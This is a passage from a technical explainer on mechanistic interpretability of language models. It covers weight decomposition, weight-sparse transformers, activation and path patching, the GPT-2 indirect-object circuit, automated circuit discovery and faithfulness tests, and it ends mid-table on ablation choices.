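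The logarithm is there because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to one rank-one matrix, and the $\beta_3$ term does not penalise merging them. Suppose a merged piece is needed at 500 positions, while two separate pieces would each be needed at 250. The $\beta_3$ term is 500 either way, but the $\beta_4$ term is about 4,480 for the merged piece and 3,990 for the pair, so minimising it favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form largely by trial and error and say they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

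Going by its published dimensions, the transformer that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it is used on. The pieces are plain matrices, but nobody has decomposed the network that determines which of them are needed for a given input.

### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose that on some input one piece adds 5 to the score of the next token "her" and another subtracts 5.

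| Piece that adds 5 | Piece that subtracts 5 | Change from the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Kept | −5 |
| Kept | Removed | +5 |
| Half removed | Kept | −2.5 |

A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once covers only the first two rows, so a list that marks both pieces as unneeded would pass. A repairer who trusted that list and removed only one of them would shift the score by 5. If the list must also pass when any combination of its unneeded pieces is removed, both pieces have to be marked as needed.

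The requirement also lets explanations of different inputs be combined. Without it, if a second input needs only the piece that adds 5, an explanation covering both inputs would include that piece without its partner and give the wrong output for the first input. A decomposition without the requirement could even consist of one invented piece for each training example, which produces the right output for that example while all the others are marked as unneeded. Such a decomposition would match the model perfectly on the training text but show nothing about how the model works.

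Random removals are a weak test for this sort of fault. With a hundred cancelling pairs, the effects of removing pieces at random strengths mostly offset one another, and the typical error is about 20. A search that removes every piece that subtracts and keeps every piece that adds produces an error of 500.

But a search can also be too strong. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little noise, some positive and some negative. A search could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative, so that a division most people would call correct is rejected. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their pieces with one set of strengths *r* shared across a whole batch of text, so the search has to find faults that affect many inputs. They don't fully answer how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking which removals someone would realistically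 want to make.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The divided model has 67 million parameters. Its 24 attention and feedforward matrices were split into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average token position needs 205 of them. The loss depends on which pieces are active.

| Pieces running | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
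|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 means only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The losses for the needed pieces alone, 2.94 and 3.02, are more informative. Their gap from the original model's 2.71 is larger than it looks, because a model improves slowly late in training, and the original had already reached those losses after about a tenth of its training. Adding back random amounts of the "unneeded" pieces improves the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so those pieces contribute something.

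The search for damaging removals gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing certain sets of supposedly unneeded pieces together can therefore change the output greatly. Finding these sets takes a long, deliberate search, and a repairer might never find one by accident, but nobody has shown that.

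To compare the weight pieces with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers at once. For a given number of active parts, the weight pieces raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the standard way, each to copy its own layer. This held however the team counted the parts. The comparison was not quite fair, because the team had trained the pieces, but not these transcoders, on the model's final output. When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. When each transcoder received the original model's activations as input, the loss rose by about 0.23 with one set of transcoders and by 0.42 with the weight pieces.

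However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each had to read the output of earlier transcoders. Those trained on one another's output raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original activations, because they had learned to correct their neighbours' errors as well as to imitate their own layer. The weight pieces raised the loss by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. I think this consistency matters more than which method reached the lowest loss, since a repairer needs a part that still works when its neighbours change.

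The number of pieces was also stable. With between half and four times the original number available, training always left 6,500 to 7,000 in use, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. The pieces themselves were less stable. In runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best-matching read and write directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. On this scale, identical directions score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good divisions. If so, two mechanics could work from equally good divisions and still disagree about what the parts are.

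### Attention split across heads

Weight pieces can also divide attention layers, which is where the previous-token head went wrong as a part. Leaving out the adjustment for distance, head *h*'s score between the vector *x* at the current position and *y* at an earlier one becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score}^h(x, y) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x)\,\big(U_c^h \cdot U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'} \cdot y)$$

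Here *c* indexes the pieces of the query matrix and *c'* indexes those of the key matrix. All heads share a piece's read direction, but its write direction has a separate section for each head, so one piece can act in several heads at once.

In the second layer, one query piece is needed at 96.7% of positions and one key piece at 99.8%. Together they favour nearby tokens in several heads. This pattern alone would be weak evidence of their role, but removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly, and removing other query pieces made no visible difference. The overlap between what the heads copy is about as small as it would be for random matrices, so the function may be spread across several heads because this allows them to carry more information.

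The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, newlines and a few words such as "and". This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, again across most of the heads. The previous-token head therefore shares at least two mechanisms with other heads.

Other pairs are more specialised. A query piece for forms of "to be" and a key piece for "it" together detect phrases such as "it is", mostly in two of the six heads. The pair also often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A substitute built from the description "detects 'it is'" would not make these errors, but the rest of the model may have adjusted to them.

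Each piece is made of the model's own weights, so a researcher can edit a piece directly. Bushnaq and colleagues did this to change how the model completes emoticons.

### Trying larger models

A four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and the first outside test of scaling was discouraging. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition to replace single feedforward matrices in existing models, including GPT-2 small. The replacements did not match the originals closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so the researchers used a variant that trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. They were comparing adversarial parameter decomposition with their own method, and may not have tuned it as its inventors would.

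Their method approximates a matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Column *i* of *A* and row *i* of *B* again form a rank-one piece, but it reads from fewer inputs and writes to fewer outputs. The method uses no importance network. An algorithm fits *A* and *B* to a sample of the layer's activations, under a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

Yan and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of transcoders on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, using less than 1% as much training data, and it produced circuits with fewer connections. Because the method is designed to produce few connections, that last result needs a control. They also tried two exact factorizations without the zeros, and these needed more connections for the same behaviour, so the zeros matter as well as the splitting. However, the fitting does not require the pieces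 to be removable in every combination, so pairs that cancel each other could go unnoticed. In their own checks, they found that pieces feeding into the nonlinearity often interact.

### Training a network to come apart

All these methods look for natural divisions in a network that has already been trained. Another option is to train a network so that its divisions are clearer from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). When each neuron has only a few connections, training is less able to spread a concept over many neurons or to give one neuron many roles.

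In one study, researchers trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with fully connected models and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one activation in four. Because they limited the number of nonzero weights rather than the model's size, they could make a model wider without adding nonzero weights, which gives the model more room to represent each concept.

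To test whether the networks could be divided into circuits, they chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model was not also doing the task elsewhere.

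The parts are neurons and channels, which did not work as parts in ordinary networks, and researchers can use them without a learned dictionary or an importance network. For a given size, however, a sparser model predicts text less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts text better and has more readable circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate, in a figure Yan and colleagues cite, that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models.

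Later work suggests that this can be partly avoided. Yan and colleagues factorized all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of the small GPT-2. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, which they trained from scratch, reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text.

A more basic difficulty for a repairer is that the sparse network is not the one with the fault. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones through trained "bridges". Without such a connection, taking apart the sparse network helps to repair the faulty one only if both work the same way.

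### Describing single weights

In a network with few weights, a single weight might be a part that someone can describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one feedforward weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on Python code matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

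They then tested each description by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applied. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, but keeping it in the described places limits the rise to 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if it applied to no more than half of the text and recovered at least 75% of the effect, and the reverse test recovered at most 25%. The second column of results counts only descriptions that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

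| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The first column is misleading on its own. In the dense models, more than a tenth of the weights seemed to have a clear role, but nearly all of those roles failed to hold on new text. In the sparse models, a fair share of the roles held, including those of roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions changes the exact rates but not the order of the four models. The programs could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to something like "a person's name" would count as a failure even if its role were clear.

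A description that passes specifies when a weight matters but not what the weight then does, so a repairer would need more information. Descriptions of weights can still reveal that a description of a neuron is too coarse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at the nine incoming weights of a neuron in the Python model that responds to numbers, and found separate weights for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" seems a fair summary of the neuron's activations, but a substitute that fit this summary by responding equally to every number would behave differently from the neuron.

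## Finding the parts that one behaviour uses

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward layers. Someone who wants to repair one behaviour has to find out which of these components the behaviour uses. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a workflow that several earlier studies had followed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a score for how strongly the model shows it. They decide how finely to divide the model, then change activations, one after another, to see which components and connections they can discard.

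### Scoring the behaviour

Given "The Colosseum is in", a model will probably continue with "Rome". To measure this behaviour, most researchers prefer a logit difference to the probability of "Rome". A logit is the number the model computes for each possible next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. If the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 0, the two are equally likely, and if it is 3, "Rome" is about 20 times as likely.

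Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why this works better in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The residual stream is a sum, so a component tends to add a fixed amount to a logit. Adding 2 to a logit could raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels out components that make every city more likely, rather than Rome in particular.

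### Patching activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Pick a second prompt that differs from the first only in the property under study, such as "The Louvre is in". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
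4. Let the later layers respond as usual, and record the logit difference.
5. Repeat for every other component.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect of a patch as the patched run's score minus the corrupted run's. Dividing by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts different prompts on one scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

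Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.4 after the patch. The score is then 3.4/4.0, or 0.85, so restoring one activation has recovered 85% of the gap. A patch that changes nothing scores 0. The score can rise above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

A patch can produce a middling score by accident. If it breaks the model so that Rome and Paris become equally likely, the logit difference becomes 0 and the normalised score is 0.25, even if the component has no connection with landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The scores of different components also do not add up to 1. A component late in the network has already received what earlier components computed from the clean prompt, so restoring it alone can bring back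 the behaviour.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The results need not agree. Suppose the behaviour depends on two components, A and B:

| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
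| Either is enough | Brings the behaviour back | No effect |

A repairer who patched in only one direction could miss both components.

### A circuit for names in GPT-2 small

Patching an attention head ordinarily changes the input to every later component. If the patch changes the model's output, the head may affect that output directly or only through a later head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. It sends the head's changed output to a single receiver, while the other components the head feeds still receive its original output.

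The method takes four runs. The first two save activations on the original and the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the original prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records what the receiver would have computed. The fourth uses the original prompt again, puts that recorded value into the receiver, and recomputes everything after it. The first two runs are reused for every sender, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes up to 290 runs for each pair of prompts, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. The method is also an approximation, because feedforward layers stay unfrozen and an effect that passes through one of them still counts as direct.

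The behaviour studied was completing sentences like "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no right answer.

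Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found three heads that directly made the right name more likely. On average, these heads' attention to that name was 0.59. To check that the heads copy the names they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors for various names through the heads' value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

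If these "name movers" will copy any name, something else must point them at Mary. The next receiver was therefore their query, which settles where they look. Path patching found four heads that steer the query away from John, the subject of the sentence. These four in turn depend on heads that notice the second "John". The whole circuit has 26 heads (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero):

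| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back at the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", look at the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end, pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from him |
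| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Make the name they look at less likely |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

This amounts to an algorithm that lists the names, crosses out the one that appears twice and outputs the one left. The negative heads don't fit the algorithm, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

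The signal that steers attention away from John could carry his name or his position in the sentence. To find out, the team replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed, and measured the logit difference.

| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
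| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These numbers roughly fit the formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 if the position is unchanged and −1 if reversed, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the model prefers John about as strongly as it originally preferred Mary. A substitute for these heads built from the description "suppresses the repeated name" would have to pass on the name's position, because passing on only the name itself would reproduce the smaller part of the effect.

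Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by fixing every other head at its average activation, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They did not subtract a corrupted baseline, so this is not the normalised score. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The results were close when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, but when they searched deliberately for sets that would produce a gap, they found some for which the two logit differences differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. In the minimality tests, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one test.

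The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. The feedforward layers stayed in place throughout the tests of the heads. Removing most of these layers one at a time did little harm, but the model could not do the task when every feedforward layer after the first was removed. The original study leaves open what these layers contribute.

Still, the circuit led to the prediction that if the model works by crossing out repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well should confuse it. When the team put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

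### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections, or edges, which is far more than its number of heads, because each head has three inputs (its query, key and value) and each input can receive the output of every component in earlier layers. Conmy and colleagues automated the search through these edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works back from the output towards the input. At each edge, ACDC replaces the value the edge carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC keeps the replacement, which removes the edge from the circuit.

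In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC has to evaluate the model again for almost every edge. Its errors come mostly from deciding on edges one at a time. When either of two edges would be enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the result can depend on the order. Small losses can also add up. With a threshold of 0.001, a thousand removals that each raised the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 0.9. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. It never recovered them when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

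The values that replace the removed edges also matter, and no single setting was best everywhere. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered them perfectly when it patched in zeros but did badly with corrupted activations. On language models they prefer corrupted activations, because zeros can take a model far from anything it normally computes.

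Edge attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates the effects instead of measuring them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, describes the method as a first-order approximation. If an edge carries the activation *a*, and *m* is the score, then

$$\text{effect of the edge} \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The last factor is the slope of the score at the clean activation. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this slope for every edge. That pass and a run on each prompt are enough to rank all 32,000 edges.

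A slope can give a wrong estimate when the response is not a straight line. For example, an activation might be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, with a score that rises by 4 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Corrupting the edge lowers the score by 4, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the method would estimate no effect. The variant with integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. At the midpoints of five equal steps, two of the slopes are 4 and the other three are 0. Their average is 1.6, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an estimated loss of 4.8, while six steps happen to give exactly 4.

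Each extra step requires another backward pass. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used five steps and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 30. Both versions treat edges separately, so they can still underestimate the importance of two edges that can each compensate for the other's removal. *CircuitKIT* recommends integrated gradients by default and reports that attribution methods scale to models with billions of parameters.

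A third approach learns which parts to keep. Every component or edge gets a gate, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to preserve the behaviour while closing as many as possible. Because the gates change together, the search can account for how parts interact. This approach usually needs several training runs for each behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* fitted gates on 13,000 examples at a range of circuit sizes, with three random seeds.

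Learned gates can be flexible enough to find circuits that do not exist. Conmy and colleagues also ran their searches on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained ability. A gate-learning method still partly matched the reset network's output, especially when closed gates passed on zeros. Researchers need to run the same control before they treat the result of such a search as a list of parts.

All these methods start again with each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program on twelve behaviours to decide which edges to cut, then froze it and tested it on seven new ones. For predicting a gendered pronoun, it kept 628 edges and recovered all seven components that earlier researchers had identified. It did not match a fresh search on size or cost. It also chose only among 3,000 edges preselected by an attribution method, so it could not find any that the method had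 missed.

The circuit for names is now commonly used as the correct answer when testing such methods, but Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by people probably include some unneeded edges and miss some important ones. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may also be partly recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, simply asked about the circuit, describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and gives the numbers of some heads.

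### The string-closing circuit

An attention head in GPT-2 small has many channels, so knowing that head 9.6 copies names leaves much of how it works unexplained. In the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, a circuit can be far more detailed. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the points where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

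Gao and colleagues found their circuits by learning gates on the nodes. Each gate is either open or shut, which gives no slope to follow, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The method produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, but it was laborious. The results depended so much on the settings that the team ran 256 trials for each combination of model and task, and they still had to remove by hand a few nodes that had almost no effect. Interpreting one circuit took a researcher about a day.

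In their clearest example, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works on tokens that combine an opening bracket with a single or double quotation mark.

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron turns positive on either kind of opening quote. It is a quote detector.
2. A second neuron in that layer is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
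3. Later, a head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
4. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. It therefore looks for the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote.
5. The head copies the type to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double closing quote and a negative value favours a single one.

To illustrate the last steps with made-up numbers, suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 4 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The quote then gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85%, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for any other token, the head outputs about +0.85 for a double quote or −0.85 for a single one, and the sign determines the answer.

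This is close to a wiring diagram. To make the model close strings with the opposite mark, a repairer could try reversing the sign of the value channel's output. However, the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other behaviours, which the change could disturb.

The description is also a simplification. Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing the query on all kinds of code, not just strings. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. So treating the query as constant removes almost a fifth of what the head contributes. Only some of the nodes kept their simple meaning across all the training text.

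### How the prompts shape the circuit

Patching can find only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the names task, using a clean prompt that mentions John and Mary, then John again.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents which names appear |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
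| John and Mary … Alice | What depends on a name appearing twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components that matter to the task |

Gao and colleagues ran into this limit with a task in which the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between the prompts would have missed the part of the circuit that carries the name forward, because its activations were the same in both. The researchers instead fixed unwanted nodes at their average over the training text, which gave worse scores but more complete circuits.

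A wider set of prompts brings a different risk. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks (adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box) in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. They scored it with the normalised formula, using the full model as the clean run and the empty circuit as the corrupted run.

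| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges belong to at least one of the separate circuits, but only 28% belong to both. Because the mixed circuit looks like a success, someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses the same parts to add numbers and search boxes.

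The same thing can happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues built variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Some of these failures may have occurred because the 5% limit removed too much of a shared mechanism, but a drop that large would still matter to anyone planning a repair. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit in every group.

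Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a case where circuits with different edges were the same mechanism. They gave five models from the Pythia family a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and must answer D. The task stayed the same, but the tokens came from common, less common or rare parts of the vocabulary. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and each of five mixtures of tokens.

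The circuits differed with token frequency, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different edges. ACDC seems to have picked one of many equally good sets each time.

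A negative result like this could simply mean that the tests were too weak, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In these models, the same procedure did find circuits that differed in function. They also found that the result depends on which connections are kept when running a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, and the looser test had hidden that the circuits were interchangeable.

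Rai and colleagues varied the form of the question, while Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens filled it, so their results don't conflict. In both studies, the overlap between two circuits' edges was a poor guide. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the typical overlap was 0.54 where circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 where they transferred only one way. Running each circuit on the other's prompts was more informative.

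Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackle the instability directly. They delete prompts at random, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this with 1,000 random selections. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, τ. With 99.9% confidence, they then guarantee that its place is safe if someone adds, removes or swaps up to *r* prompts, where

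$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and *p* is the chance of deleting each prompt. The reasoning is simple enough to follow with numbers. Let *p* be 0.6 and suppose a component appears in 96% of runs. If someone swaps one prompt, 60% of the runs never see it, so at worst the component loses 40 points and keeps a majority at 56%. Two swaps could cost 64 points and the majority with them. With τ at 0.95, the formula accordingly gives *r* = 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time raises *r* to 59, but then the original set has to be large enough for a hundredth of it to reveal the circuit.

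Anani and colleagues applied this to edge attribution with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small. For the names task, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach full accuracy, while the ordinary method needed 30%. Certification filters out edges that were included because of a few odd prompts, and it takes only about 2.4 times as much computing time because the runs share most of their calculations. The guarantee covers only limited edits to one set of prompts, so it doesn't extend to another variant of a task, as tested by Rai and colleagues, where every prompt is different.

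On a harder version of the names task with unfamiliar prompts, GPT-2 small was right 79% of the time and its certified circuit was right 91% of the time. The circuit is more accurate because it leaves out whatever causes some of the model's mistakes, which also makes it an incomplete description of the model. Someone trying to repair the model would be looking for those missing parts.

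## Testing a circuit by removing parts

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a component that detects the heads and necks of animals facing right. Researchers named it after the pictures that activate it. Removing it made the network misclassify animals facing right, as one would predict from the name. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gave this as one reason to think that researchers were right about what such components do.

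### Necessary and sufficient

To test a whole circuit, researchers remove it and see whether the behaviour fails. If it does, the circuit is necessary. They can also remove everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. An ignition key, for example, is necessary for starting a car but not sufficient. If a network has two independent ways of reaching an answer, each is sufficient but not necessary, because the network can still reach the answer when one is removed.

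Both tests also work in reverse on a corrupted prompt, where the researcher restores the behaviour instead of destroying it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations:

| Prompt | Activations the researcher replaces | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted values | The behaviour fails |
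| Clean | All the others, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | All the others, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

To show that a circuit is sufficient, researchers have either removed the parts outside it and checked that the behaviour survives, or put clean values into its components during a corrupted run and checked that the behaviour returns. The first test is harder to pass, because in the second the clean values can also reach the output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

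### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into three criteria for their circuit for names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. $M$ is the whole model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the set of components $K$.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components.
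- Minimality: for every component $v$ of the circuit, there is some set $K$ of the others for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose a model has two chains of components, A and B. The logit difference is 3 if at least one chain works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since its logit difference is 3, the same as the whole model's. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

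A circuit with both chains is complete. Removing any one component does not change the score, because the other chain still works, so testing components one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. This is why the definition of minimality includes the set $K$. When $K$ is chain B, removing any link of A as well lowers the score from 3 to 0.

Nobody can test completeness in full, because even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Faithfulness is much easier to measure, but the wrong circuit can score better on it. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Yet removing random sets of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was clearly less complete.

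### What to put in the gap

A researcher who removes a component has to replace its activation with another value, usually zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another prompt (resampling). For example, a head might output 10.5 when a statement is true and 9.5 when it is false, with later layers treating anything above 10 as "true".

| Ablation | Value on a true statement | Value on a false statement | What later layers receive |
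|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 9.5 | The right answer |
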